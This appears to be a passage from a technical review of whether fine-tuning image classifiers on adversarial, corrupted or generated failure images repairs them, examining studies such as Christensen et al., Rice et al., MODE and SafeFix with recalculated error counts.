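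Now suppose that fine-tuning on the altered image changes the score to 4a − b − 0.9. The altered image then scores 1.4 − 0.35 − 0.9 = 0.15, so the classifier gets it right, and the original image still scores 0.9. But the weight on b is now negative, so a new FGSM search raises b instead of lowering it. This gives (0.35, 0.85), which scores 1.4 − 0.85 − 0.9 = −0.35. The classifier misclassifies this image by a wider margin than it did the first altered image.

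Any fresh attack on a linear score like this one lowers it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 5 both before and after fine-tuning, so the drop is 1.25 points each time. To withstand a fresh search, the classifier has to give the unaltered image a score of more than 1.25. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of images only requires it to correct the old failure, which takes a positive score at one particular point.

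This can happen in more ways in a deep network, which has many more weights and directions of attack. Catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses its resistance to PGD, is an extreme case. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a hidden trigger. According to this account, FGSM's single step produces only a narrow range of alterations, and the network learns to respond to them as it would to a trigger.

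Christensen and colleagues ran the harder test on ImageNet classifiers. They altered 50,000 training photographs with APT, their GAN-based editing method, and fine-tuned PRIME-ResNet50 on the results. They did the same with PGD and with SSAH, an attack that hides its changes in fine detail, and fine-tuned another version on all three kinds of image. They then ran each attack again on every fine-tuned classifier, using 3,000 validation photographs. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the new images.

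| Fine-tuned on | New APT images | New PGD images | New SSAH images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original classifier) | 57.7% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| APT images | 60.2% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| PGD images | 51.2% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| SSAH images | 54.6% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| All three | 56.5% | 3.0% | 0.9% |

Training on APT images raised accuracy on new APT images by 2.5 percentage points, or about 75 of the 3,000 images. If the two tests were independent samples, the margin of error on the difference would also be about 2.5 points. The tests used the same photographs, which probably makes the real margin smaller, so the gain is likely real but small. APT had lowered the original classifier's accuracy by 19.4 points, and fine-tuning recovered about an eighth of that.

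Fine-tuning on PGD images helped even less. Accuracy on new PGD images rose from 2.4% to 3.0%, a gain of about 18 images, which could be chance. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, it was 96%. The comparison isn't controlled, since the datasets, networks and attacks differ, but the main difference is probably that Christensen and colleagues attacked the fine-tuned classifier, while Feng and colleagues reused images that had fooled the old one.

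### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training closes this loophole by attacking the current weights at every step, and it makes networks much harder to fool, but it can still overfit. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked robust error, the share of test images that a classifier gets wrong under PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, it dropped to 43.2% shortly after the learning rate fell at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. They named this pattern robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

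| Dataset | Pixel limit (ε) | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The lowest errors are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues picked the best epoch by its test error. However, the 8.2-point gap on CIFAR-10, about 820 of 10,000 images, is much too large to come from that choice alone. The final ImageNet figure is less certain because it varied widely over the last five epochs.

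In ordinary training, the test error usually keeps improving, or at least doesn't get much worse, as the network trains for longer. Adversarial training overfits more, even though the attack produces new alterations in every epoch, because it always alters the same training photographs (50,000 for CIFAR-10). A network can learn to resist every attack on those photographs without learning to resist attacks on others. Generating new images throughout training therefore prevents overfitting to particular alterations, but not to particular seed photographs.

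Rice and colleagues tried several remedies for overfitting. Lowering the learning rate more gradually still led to overfitting, and the best result during training was worse. Penalties on large weights and common forms of data augmentation did no better than early stopping, which keeps the version with the lowest robust error on held-out images. Only adding unlabelled images gave better results at some epochs, but those results were very unstable. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached a robust error of 43.2% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the 43.4% reported earlier for TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%.

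Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, call the cause an open problem and propose an explanation based on features that classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. In a photograph of a car, the wheels raise the scores of both classes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car class scores 4, the truck class 2 and the other eight CIFAR-10 classes 0. The probability of a car is then 0.78, and the loss is 0.25. If the network stops using the wheels but makes up the lost car score from features that only cars have, the truck score falls to 0 and the loss to 0.15. Late in training, when the loss on attacked images is already low, giving up shared features is one of the remaining ways to reduce it.

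Wei and colleagues measured the similarity between the features used for each pair of classes. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, the similarity grew until epoch 108, when robust test accuracy peaked, and then shrank. They also examined attacked photographs that the classifier got right at its peak and wrong at the end. In one photograph of a car, the earlier version responded to the whole car, including a wheel, and the final version only to the roof. Shared features such as wheels would have helped on new photographs, because a wheel rules out birds, cats and six other classes even when an attack has obscured everything else.

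This evidence is mostly correlational, since shared features might decline alongside robustness without causing it to fall. The explanation does fit another finding, that soft labels reduce robust overfitting. A soft label gives some probability to similar classes, such as "truck" for a photograph of a car, so the network is penalized less for using the wheels. Wei and colleagues cite an increase in robust accuracy from 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10 with such labels.

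Robust overfitting also produces robustness negative flips, which are test images that resist attack in the most robust version of a network but not in the final one. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that the final network still classifies these images correctly when they are unaltered, but that they now lie closer to a decision boundary.

Newer training methods have not made early stopping unnecessary in general. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tests Muon, a recent alternative to the usual rules for updating weights. Muon learned faster than the standard methods, reaching 40% to 44% robust accuracy within 10 to 15 epochs while plain gradient descent was at 25% to 35%, but it also overfitted late in training. The paper recommends keeping the version of the model with the highest robust accuracy on validation images. *Algorithms for Adversarially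 Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports an exception, a method called BETA that treats the attack and the training as two linked problems. The last version of the model trained with BETA was about as robust as the best one. With early stopping, however, BETA did about as well as the other methods, so its main advantage is that it doesn't need to stop at the right moment.

These results support repairing a classifier with a short fine-tuning run and frequent checks against new attacks on validation images. Rice and colleagues found that error was lowest soon after the learning rate fell, then rose in the following epochs. Fine-tuning also uses a low learning rate, so many epochs on a few generated images may raise error in the same way, although their experiments trained networks from scratch and did not test this directly.

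### Does training on one generator help against another?

Christensen and colleagues also tested each fine-tuned classifier on the attacks left out of its fine-tuning. Their table shows that fine-tuning on APT images slightly raised accuracy on PGD images, from 2.4% to 2.5%, and on SSAH images, from 0.7% to 1.0%, although they write that it lowered both. Accuracy on APT images fell from 57.7% to 51.2% after fine-tuning on PGD images and to 54.6% after fine-tuning on SSAH images. The drop to 51.2% amounts to 195 images, about five times what sampling error would typically produce.

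They also write that fine-tuning on all three kinds of image improved performance. According to the table, it raised accuracy by 0.6 points on PGD images and 0.2 on SSAH images, but lowered it by 1.2 on APT images, compared with no fine-tuning. Adding APT images to the mixture seems to have offset most of the harm that PGD and SSAH images did to accuracy on APT images.

Fine-tuning on PGD images may have caused the 6.5-point drop by making the classifier easier to fool with realistic edits, or by making it worse at recognising photographs in general. Measuring the fine-tuned classifiers' accuracy on the unaltered validation photographs would help to tell these apart, since a general loss would show up there as well. A control fine-tuned on 50,000 unaltered photographs would also help.

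Training on PGD images generated only once is also a poor version of PGD training. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on regenerated PGD images reached 37.3% robust accuracy on ImageNet at its best epoch, compared with 3.0% for Christensen and colleagues' classifier. The networks and attack settings differed, but a gap this large suggests that Christensen and colleagues' table is better evidence about fine-tuning on fixed images than about full adversarial training.

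### Gradient attacks and image transformations

Yang and colleagues compared retraining on gradient attacks with retraining on images from DeepHunter, a fuzzer that applies random transformations such as rotation, blur and brightness changes. They replicated and extended an earlier study, using MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images with higher resolution than the other three.

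Gradient attacks found more failures than DeepHunter (p < 0.001), but retraining on gradient attacks did not correct the failures that DeepHunter found. Accuracy on DeepHunter's images fell after this retraining (p = 0.024). Retraining on DeepHunter's images also did not correct the failures that gradient attacks found.

One explanation, proposed in the earlier study, is that gradient attacks only change pixel values, whereas DeepHunter can also move or blur parts of the image. To test this, Yang and colleagues built two versions of DeepHunter. One could only change contrast, brightness and individual pixels or add noise, and the other could only translate, scale, shear, rotate or blur. If the explanation were right, retraining on gradient attacks should have helped more against the first version. It did not, so the two methods appear to find different weaknesses even when both only change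 pixel values. The direction of the change may matter, since a gradient attack picks the worst direction for each pixel separately, while a change in brightness shifts every pixel the same way.

The p-values show the direction of an effect but not its size, so the loss on transformed images could be a fraction of a point or several points. Yang and colleagues also tested six hypotheses, and correcting for that many tests would lower the usual threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, which the p-value of 0.024 does not meet. Retraining also lowered accuracy on ordinary images (p = 0.002), so some or all of the loss on DeepHunter's images could be the same general loss, with no special conflict between the two kinds of failure. Either way, the retrained classifiers did not get better at transformed images, so these results give no evidence that the repair carries over.

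Yang and colleagues also asked whether neuron coverage can identify the images that are most useful for retraining a classifier. They collected two groups of misclassified images, one of images that raised coverage and one of images that did not, and retrained copies of the classifiers on each group. They compared the copies on eleven measures, including the misclassification rate on adversarial images, the classifier's confidence in its wrong answers, and how well the adversarial images survived blurring and compression. None of the measures differed significantly, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487.

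The comparison is well designed, because both groups consisted of failures and differed only in coverage. It can't rule out a small benefit, and two of the p-values were not far above 0.05. But Feng and colleagues similarly found that images with high coverage gave less improvement than images with high uncertainty. Together, the two studies give little reason to expect that choosing failures by coverage will make a repair more general.

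### Blur, noise and new classes

The attacks described so far search for a change that defeats a particular classifier. Fixed corruptions, such as blur, make transfer simpler to test because the same corruption can be applied to every classifier without repeating a search. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of ViT-B/16 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs each. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and repeatedly combines information from all of them. The researchers blurred the photographs for three copies and added random noise for three others, using a different strength for each copy.

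Fine-tuning on blur improved accuracy on blurred photographs that the networks had not seen. Of 1,000 such photographs, the original network got 64.9% right, the copy trained on the mildest blur got 72.5%, and the copy trained on the strongest blur got 75.3%. The mildest blur gave nearly three quarters of the largest gain, so the network had learned to handle more than one exact strength of blur. Fine-tuning on noise produced a similar pattern on new noisy photographs.

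The copies trained on one corruption, blur or noise, were no better than the original classifier on the other. They were not noticeably worse on it either, or on unaltered photographs. Blur removes fine detail and noise adds it, so a more similar pair, such as blur and fog, might have shown more transfer. Gao and colleagues leave transfer within a family of corruptions to future work.

They also looked inside the networks. A network that had learned to ignore blur would have similar internal signals for a sharp photograph and its blurred copy. They checked this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break another network's signals into many separate features, only a few of which are active for any one image. They compared each photograph's features near the end of the vision transformer with those of its blurred copy. The similarity was almost the same in the fine-tuned network as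 in the original.

However, when the researchers read off the network's provisional answer after each layer, the fine-tuned copies reached the correct class earlier than the original did, especially on blurred photographs. One interpretation is that the network already had most of the features for recognising a blurred object, and fine-tuning taught it to use them better. That would explain both the quick gains and the lack of transfer, because a new way of using features that survive blur need not help with noise. This interpretation is tentative, because the researchers compared features at only one point in the network, and sparse autoencoders capture a network's signals only approximately.

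A repair can also fail to carry over to classes that were absent from the training images. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) tests this with vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. Its method tunes the text prompts on adversarial images from some of the classes and leaves most of the model unchanged. The tuned model is then tested on images from both the trained classes and new ones, attacked using PGD with ε = 4/255. Averaged over eleven datasets, it correctly classified 27.5% of the attacked images from trained classes and 15.7% of those from new ones. Changing the learning rate or training length changed the size of the gap but did not remove it.

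Much of the difference between trained and new classes comes from ordinary accuracy, which was 60.0% on the trained classes and 39.0% on the new ones. Under attack, the model kept about 46% of its correct answers on trained classes and about 40% on new ones, so some of the resistance extended to classes that the tuning had never used. The resistance was weaker against an attack that the researchers designed for this method. The attack steers each image towards the three wrong classes that the model is most likely to confuse with the right one, and it reduced accuracy to 23.6% on the trained classes and 13.7% on the new ones.

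## Do real images that were misclassified come right?

Most of the tests so far used images that a generator or a researcher had altered. People who rely on a classifier usually care more about its errors on ordinary images, such as a hastily written 3 or a squirrel misclassified as a sea lion. Several studies report large gains on real images after retraining, but what those gains mean depends on how the experiments were run.

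### Early claims

Pei and colleagues tried to correct three small digit classifiers, LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, with images from DeepXplore. They added 100 of these images to the 60,000 MNIST training digits and trained for five more epochs. For comparison, they did the same with 100 randomly selected images and with 100 images from a gradient attack. Adding DeepXplore's images raised accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than adding either of the other sets.

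The 1 to 3 points are the lead over networks trained with the other two kinds of added image, which can differ from the gain over the original network. In the paper's main experiments, the three networks started at 98.33% (LeNet-1), 98.59% and 98.96%, so none could have gained more than 1.67 points. A 3-point lead is possible only if the comparison networks lost accuracy or the starting networks were weaker than those in the main experiments. A large effect would also be surprising because the new images made up only 500 of the 300,500 that each network saw in five epochs.

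DeepXplore's main runs took their seeds from the test sets, but Pei and colleagues do not say where the seeds for the retraining experiment came from. If those were also test digits, the direct effect on the score would be small, because at most 100 of the 10,000 test digits would have an altered copy in the training set. The search also starts only from digits on which all three networks agree, and the networks nearly always classify those correctly already. Such overlap between test and training data could not explain a lead of 1 to 3 points.

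In *DeepKnowledge*, Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas (2024) reported a similar gain with real images instead of generated ones. Their method looks for neurons that respond similarly when a network sees an unfamiliar kind of data, such as clothing instead of digits, and selects the images that activate those neurons most. They selected retraining images from 40% of the test set and measured accuracy on the other 60%. The accuracy of a LeNet-1 on MNIST rose from 97.75% to 98.84%. On 6,000 digits, that is a drop from 135 errors to about 70.

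Missaoui and colleagues report adding 6,000 images for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10, which does not fit this design, because 40% of either standard test set is only 4,000 images. If some of the rest came from the other 60%, the networks trained on images that were later used to score them. One result also suggests this. A ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 93.05% to 99.88%, which would mean that a few thousand extra images removed 98% of its errors. The other gains were between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points.

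In the same experiment, the researchers retrained LeNet-1 on images generated with PGD, and its accuracy on ordinary digits fell to 9.74%, about what guessing would achieve. All five networks they tested had similar drops. Goodfellow and colleagues had lowered a digit network's test error by mixing adversarial digits with ordinary ones, so the cause is more likely something in this retraining procedure, such as too few ordinary images or wrong labels, than adversarial images in general.

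A third study, *MODE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2018), reported an even larger rise. It chose the class on which each classifier did worst and retrained the classifier to improve it. Over 30 cases with handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, average accuracy on the worst class rose from 75% to 93%. Accuracy over all classes rose from 85% to 93%.

Ma and colleagues started with weak classifiers, trained on only 30% of the data, and held back 50% for the repair. Their digit classifiers began at 82% to 89% accuracy, while the digit networks in DeepXplore were above 98%. Almost any further training would correct many of the errors that a lightly trained classifier makes. The researchers also checked the test set after every 2,000 added images and stopped once accuracy had risen enough. This checking probably inflated the results only slightly, since no digit or clothing classifier needed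 more than two batches.

### What happened when MODE trained on the failures themselves

MODE chooses images to add by first working out which internal signals lead to a classifier's errors, rather than simply adding the images it got wrong. To find these signals, it freezes the network up to one of its hidden layers and trains a new output layer on top. The weights of the new layer show how much each signal counts towards each class. MODE takes the difference between these weights for the images that the classifier correctly called a 1 and for those it wrongly called a 1. It then scores each candidate image by multiplying its signals by these differences and adding up the results.

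Suppose, with invented figures, that three signals have weights of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.2 for correct 1s, and 0.5, 0.7 and −0.2 for digits misclassified as 1s. Subtracting the first set from the second gives −0.4, 0.6 and 0, so the second signal is the misleading one. A candidate 1 with signals (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) scores −0.26, and another with signals (0.6, 0.9, 0.3) scores 0.30. MODE selects the first because its misleading signal is weaker. It may select images that the classifier already gets right.

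Ma and colleagues compared this with retraining on the misclassified images alone, which raised average accuracy on the worst class only from 75% to 78% over the same 30 cases and left overall accuracy at 85%. In one example, a classifier recognized 81% of 1s. Training on all the 1s it had misclassified lowered this to 77%, while 500 images chosen by MODE plus 1,500 random ones raised it to 91%. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting, since the network learns features peculiar to the misclassified images. Fine-tuning on generated failures could cause the same problem, because it also gives the classifier a concentrated set of unusual images.

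Even well-chosen images lowered accuracy when they made up too much of the added set. Repair was slow when 5% of the added images were selected and the rest were random, and quickest when 25% were selected. At 45%, accuracy on the worst class rose quickly at first, but then both worst-class and overall accuracy declined.

Untargeted generated images did worse than the images MODE selected. For a classifier that recognized 74% of 5s, Ma and colleagues generated 40,000 new digits with each of 14 GANs. Half of these sets improved neither overall accuracy nor accuracy on 5s, and none raised accuracy on 5s above 83%, whereas MODE reached 94%. However, MODE can select from either GAN images or real images that the researchers had held back, and they do not make clear which it used here. If it used real ones, some of its lead came from better images rather than better selection.

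In a separate test, Ma and colleagues used GANs to make both the added images and the validation images. The classifiers were stronger, starting at between 87.3% and 95.2% accuracy, and gained less. Two digit classifiers rose from 95.2% to 97.4% and from 93.4% to 96.8%. Adding random images from the same GANs changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Sixteen repair methods under one protocol

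The early studies used different networks, starting points and test rules, so their gains are hard to compare. You et al. tested 16 methods with the same procedure on five datasets, looking at errors on unaltered test images. The table gives the starting point for each dataset. UTKFace contains photographs of faces, and CIFAR-10S is a version of CIFAR-10 in which only some photographs are in colour.

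| Dataset | Network | Starting accuracy | Errors on the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet5 | 97.90% | 105 of 5,000 |
| UTKFace | FaceNet | 90.33% | 191 of 1,976 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 86.22% | 689 of 5,000 |
| CIFAR-10S | ResNet18 | 65.54% | 3,446 of 10,000 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 71.70% | 7,075 of 25,000 |

The methods that You and colleagues call model-level, which adjust the whole network, did best, correcting 14.82% of these errors on average. Methods that change selected neurons corrected 7.32%, and methods that change selected layers corrected 5.99%. The model-level methods raised accuracy by an average of only 0.17% in relative terms. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, that would mean 0.15 percentage points, or about seven photographs in 5,000. The other two groups lowered accuracy on average.

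The 14.82% covers six methods, and only two of them, FSGMix and DeepRepair, train on newly made images. Both start from failures but don't search for new ones, so none of the 16 methods fine-tunes on the output of an adversarial search. Of the other four, Apricot trains copies of the network on different parts of the training set and moves the network's weights towards those of the copies that answer correctly. Editable Training changes the loss function so that the network becomes easier to correct later. HUDD and HybridRepair add selected real images.

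On MNIST, FSGMix corrected 17.78% of the errors and DeepRepair corrected 22.54%. FSGMix corrected about 19 digits, but accuracy rose by only 0.15 points, or seven or eight digits, because the classifier began to misclassify some digits it had previously got right. FSGMix was one of only three methods that never lowered accuracy on any dataset, and its relative gains were between 0.03% and 0.23%. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 86.22% to 86.25%, or one or two more photographs classified correctly.

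These repair rates are no higher than chance can produce. Repeating the training with no new images corrected between 18% and 41% of the old errors in experiments by Bhojanapalli, Yan and their colleagues. Fine-tuning with small weight updates should change fewer predictions by chance than a complete second run, so some of the 14.82% may be real improvement. You and colleagues did not include plain further training among the 16 methods, so their study cannot separate real improvement from chance.

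HUDD stands out among the methods that train on real images. It groups failing images by the network's internal heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that mattered for the answer, and retrains on images similar to the typical members of each group. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-10S by 5% in relative terms, or a little over three percentage points. That classifier had the most errors to correct, and HUDD's images came from the half of the original test set that You and colleagues had set aside for repair, so they closely resembled the final test images.

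You et al. count 63 combinations of method and dataset that worked at all. Only 11 of them corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and ten of those 11 used model-level methods. The methods that corrected the most errors generally changed the network most, and they usually made more new errors as well.

The effects also shrank as the networks grew. Apricot corrected more than 70% of LeNet5's errors on MNIST but only 2.62% of ResNet18's errors on CIFAR-10S, where accuracy fell slightly. On ImageNet, Apricot lowered accuracy by more than ten points. Arachne corrected at most 0.34% of the ImageNet errors, about 24 photographs out of 7,075. FSGMix, DeepRepair and HUDD did better on ImageNet, which You and colleagues take as a sign that fine-tuning and retraining can work on large models.

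Network size may not fully explain this pattern. The larger networks were also used on harder datasets, and the LeNet5 was not a strong digit classifier before repair. After ordinary training, Pei and colleagues' LeNet-5 had about half the error rate of this one. Many of the MNIST errors may have been ones that better training would have avoided, which would make every repair method look good on that dataset.

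### Editing training photographs to show rare features

FSGMix and DeepRepair change colours, textures and angles across the whole training set. The more recent *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first identifies which kinds of image the classifier gets wrong, then generates more of them. It is based on the idea that many errors come from features that are rare in the training data, such as a fabric purse when most purses in the photographs are leather.

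SafeFix first uses a question-answering model to assign attributes such as colour, texture and background to the validation images, and groups images that share an attribute into slices. It marks a slice for repair if the slice makes up less than 5% of the images and the classifier is at least one percentage point less accurate on it than overall. It then edits training photographs to have the rare attribute, using Stable Diffusion with an add-on called ControlNet that keeps the outlines of the original. For example, a black plastic backpack becomes a pink fabric one with the same shape. The edited image keeps its label. A second model, which takes images and text, checks that the attribute and the labelled object are both present, and SafeFix discards the images that fail.

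Xu and colleagues tested this on ten ImageNet classes, including backpacks, mugs and park benches, with 10,400 training and 2,600 validation photographs. Training a ResNet-18 with 100 added pink or fabric images raised accuracy from 71.81% to 74.08% overall, from 69.90% to 74.76% on the pink slice, and from 65.85% to 75.61% on the fabric slice. The validation photographs are real and unaltered, and the earlier studies mostly lacked this kind of evidence.

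The slices are small. Xu and colleagues do not report their sizes for these ten classes, but the percentages and the 5% limit narrow them down. The pink figures fit a rise from 72 to 77 correct answers out of 103. The fabric figures fit a rise from 27 to 31 out of 41, or two or three times those numbers. The classifier therefore made a net gain of five correct answers on pink objects and four, eight or twelve on fabric ones.

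Overall, the new classifier got 59 more photographs right. At most 17 of these were in the two targeted slices, and at least 42 were among the other photographs, on which accuracy rose by about two points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the gains were concentrated on the targeted slices, which is true of the percentage gains but not of the number of photographs.

It is also doubtful that the pink slice was a weakness. At the classifier's average accuracy, it would have got 74 of the 103 pink objects right, and it got 72. Xu and colleagues considered 15 colours, 13 backgrounds and 7 textures in these three categories alone, and among so many slices, several will fall a point or two below average by chance. They also chose the slices and measured the repair on the same validation images. A slice that looked bad partly by chance will tend to improve on the next run, whatever they add to the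 training set.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues had a CIFAR-100 classifier with a similar error rate, and a second training run changed 8.4% of its answers from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right. At that rate, a second run would correct roughly nine of the 103 pink objects and get roughly nine others newly wrong. The net change would often be four or more in either direction, so the net gain of five could be chance. The fabric gain is harder to explain by chance if the slice had 123 images than if it had 41. The overall gain of 59 photographs is nearly three times the typical chance difference for 2,600 images, so it is more likely to be real than the gain on either slice.

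Even so, the result depends on a single run of the original classifier, for which Xu and colleagues report no repeats. They trained the ResNet-18 with six kinds of added images, in three amounts each, and all 18 versions beat the original, including those given generic pictures. Either any added images help, or the original run scored a little low by chance, which made every addition look better than it was.

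Correcting a few errors can take thousands of added images. In a second task, the classifier had to decide whether a person in a photograph was wearing lipstick, and people with red hair were one of the groups it did poorly on. Xu and colleagues added 10,000 edited images to the 80,000 in the training set, which made red hair about four times as common. Accuracy on red-haired people rose by between 1 and 1.5 percentage points, so the classifier got eight or nine more of the 621 in the validation set right.

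### Does it help to target the failures?

If most of SafeFix's gain fell outside its targets, adding untargeted images might help nearly as much. Xu and colleagues' comparisons can test this because each method added the same number of images. The table gives the ResNet-18's accuracy on the ten ImageNet classes, which was 71.81% with no added images.

| Added images | Aimed at weak slices? | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
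|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiBug, prompts that name only the class | No | 71.98% | 72.09% | 72.01% |
| Mask-ControlNet | No | 72.98% | 72.60% | 72.11% |
| DA-CDM | No | 73.05% | 73.51% | 73.90% |
| HiBug, prompts that describe weak slices | Yes | 73.27% | 72.73% | 73.12% |
| SafeFix, filter by the Qwen model | Yes | 74.08% | 73.12% | 73.65% |
| SafeFix, filter by the LLaVA model | Yes | 73.76% | 73.80% | 74.53% |

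The two HiBug rows are the most direct comparison. Both methods generate pictures from text prompts with a diffusion model. One uses only "a photo of" the class, while the other adds the colour, texture and setting of images that the classifier tends to get wrong. The more detailed prompts did better by about one point on average, or 26 photographs. Part of that lead could come from longer prompts producing more varied pictures, whichever slice they describe.

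DA-CDM makes new versions of training photographs from their outlines, as SafeFix does, but without targeting the classifier's weaknesses. DA-CDM averaged 73.49% over the three amounts of generated images, and the six SafeFix runs averaged 73.82%, a difference of about nine photographs out of 2,600. With 1,000 images, DA-CDM beat the version of SafeFix that uses the Qwen filter. On this dataset, the untargeted method achieved more than four fifths of SafeFix's gain over the original classifier.

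SafeFix did better on the lipstick task. Its six ResNet-18 runs averaged 91.49%, compared with 90.91% for the best untargeted method and 90.68% for the original classifier. Its lead over the untargeted method was 0.58 points, or about 115 of 20,000 photographs. Targeting again explains little of this lead, and better images mattered more. With 1,000 images, HiBug's class prompts reached 90.87% and its prompts for weak slices reached 90.93%, a difference of 12 photographs. Accuracy rose to 91.35% when Xu and colleagues replaced the images generated from text with edits of real training photographs, and to 91.69% when they also added the filter.

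The choice of slice also made little difference to overall accuracy. Adding 1,000 images of sad faces gave 91.68%, and adding 1,000 images combining red hair, brown skin and a sad expression gave 91.69%. With a vision transformer, a different type of network, Mask-ControlNet reached 87.88% with 10,000 images and SafeFix reached about 87.1%, although Xu and colleagues write that SafeFix had the highest accuracy for every network and number of added images.

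One experiment supports targeting the slices a model gets wrong, at least for accuracy on those slices. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, was unusually inaccurate on people with yellow hair. Red hair was also rare in the training data, but CLIP was not weak on it. Adding images of yellow-haired people raised accuracy on that slice by 5.14 points, while adding images of red-haired people lowered accuracy on the red-haired slice by 0.81 points. So rarity alone was a poor guide to which images would help. Overall accuracy rose by a similar amount in both cases, so a developer who measured only overall accuracy would have missed the difference.

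MODE gives stronger evidence for targeting. For face recognition, eyeglass detection and age estimation, Ma and colleagues had no GANs, so both MODE and the random baseline drew 1,000 images from held-back real data. Over the six cases, MODE's images raised overall accuracy by 11 points on average, and the random images raised it by 3. Both sets of images were real, so image quality does not explain the difference. The classifiers were weak, with accuracies of 25% to 83%. Choosing images well can clearly reduce the amount of data such classifiers need, but a classifier that is already 98% accurate has fewer broad gaps for the added images to fill.

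Methods that train on generated images also differ in much more than what they target. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, reviewed methods that use diffusion models to enlarge small training sets. They found that earlier studies used different datasets, splits, image generators, classifiers and training schedules, which makes the reported gains hard to compare. They re-implemented the main methods in a single codebase and separated three choices: whether to adapt the diffusion model to the data, how to generate the images, and how to use them in training.

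Each of these choices can affect results in ways that look like the effect of targeting. Images generated from text alone often differ in style from the real training data, so many methods start from a real photograph, add noise to it and have the diffusion model remove the noise. The strength setting controls how much noise is added. In a 1,000-step process, a strength of 0.3 adds 300 steps' worth of noise and preserves most of the photograph. A strength of 0.9 preserves little of it, so the results are more varied but more likely to lose the labelled object. If a method that targets failures uses a strength of 0.3 and an untargeted one generates from text alone, they differ in both targeting and starting point, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered.

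It also matters whether a method adds generated images to the real photographs or uses them to replace real photographs at random with a fixed probability. Adding 1,000 images to SafeFix's 10,400 means about 10% more weight updates over the same 20 epochs, while replacement leaves the number unchanged. A fair test of targeting would keep the generator, filter, strength and number of updates fixed and change only which training photographs or attributes the method starts from.

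Developers can also look for failures on real images instead of generating them. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduces a tool for this called AdaVision. A person describes a group of images in words, such as a rare object in an odd setting, and the tool retrieves matching photographs from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of images from the web. The person marks the ones the classifier gets wrong, and the tool then searches for more images like those. It also suggests new groups to try.

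The researchers then fine-tuned the classifier on failures from these groups. They reported that it improved on other images from the same groups that it had not trained on, and that its accuracy on ordinary test images did not fall. Xu and colleagues warn that this kind of fine-tuning can make a classifier worse on images it used to get right. Their concern is reasonable, since fine-tuning on failures alone risks forgetting, but it does not match what the AdaVision study reported. Searching has a clear advantage over generation because the photographs are real and a person has looked at each one that counts as a failure. However, it takes human time for every group and can find only the kinds of image that people have already put on the web.

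### Photographs that are hard without any alteration

The photograph of a fox squirrel that a classifier labelled a sea lion comes from a collection now usually called ImageNet-A, a demanding test for any repair. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) gathered 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. They kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so other networks' scores are more informative than that network's. A DenseNet-121, which does about as well as a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, got only about 2% right.

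This low score makes ImageNet-A useful for measuring repair. On ordinary test images, a second network corrects perhaps a fifth of the first one's errors by chance. On ImageNet-A, a different network of similar quality corrects almost none, so the networks mostly share these errors. If fine-tuning on generated images raised a ResNet-50's score to 15%, churn would be unlikely to explain the increase. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the data augmentation methods of the time hardly helped, and that training on other public datasets gave only limited gains.

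Scores have risen a lot since then. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) reported that the largest version of CLIP got 77.1% of ImageNet-A right without any training on ImageNet labels. A ResNet-101 that matched CLIP's 76.2% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs got 2.7% of ImageNet-A right. In 2022, CoCa, a larger model of the same general kind, reached 90.2%.

These models did not improve by training on failures. CLIP learned from 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, which are far more varied than ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs. Some of the ImageNet-A photographs came from public websites and may have been in that data, which could have raised the scores a little, but the gap between 2.7% and 77.1% is much larger than any gain on real images reported in the repair studies for a classifier of similar size. A developer whose classifier fails on natural photographs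 may therefore gain more by starting from a model with broader training than by repairing the old one, if the application can run the larger model.

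## What happens to images the classifier had got right?

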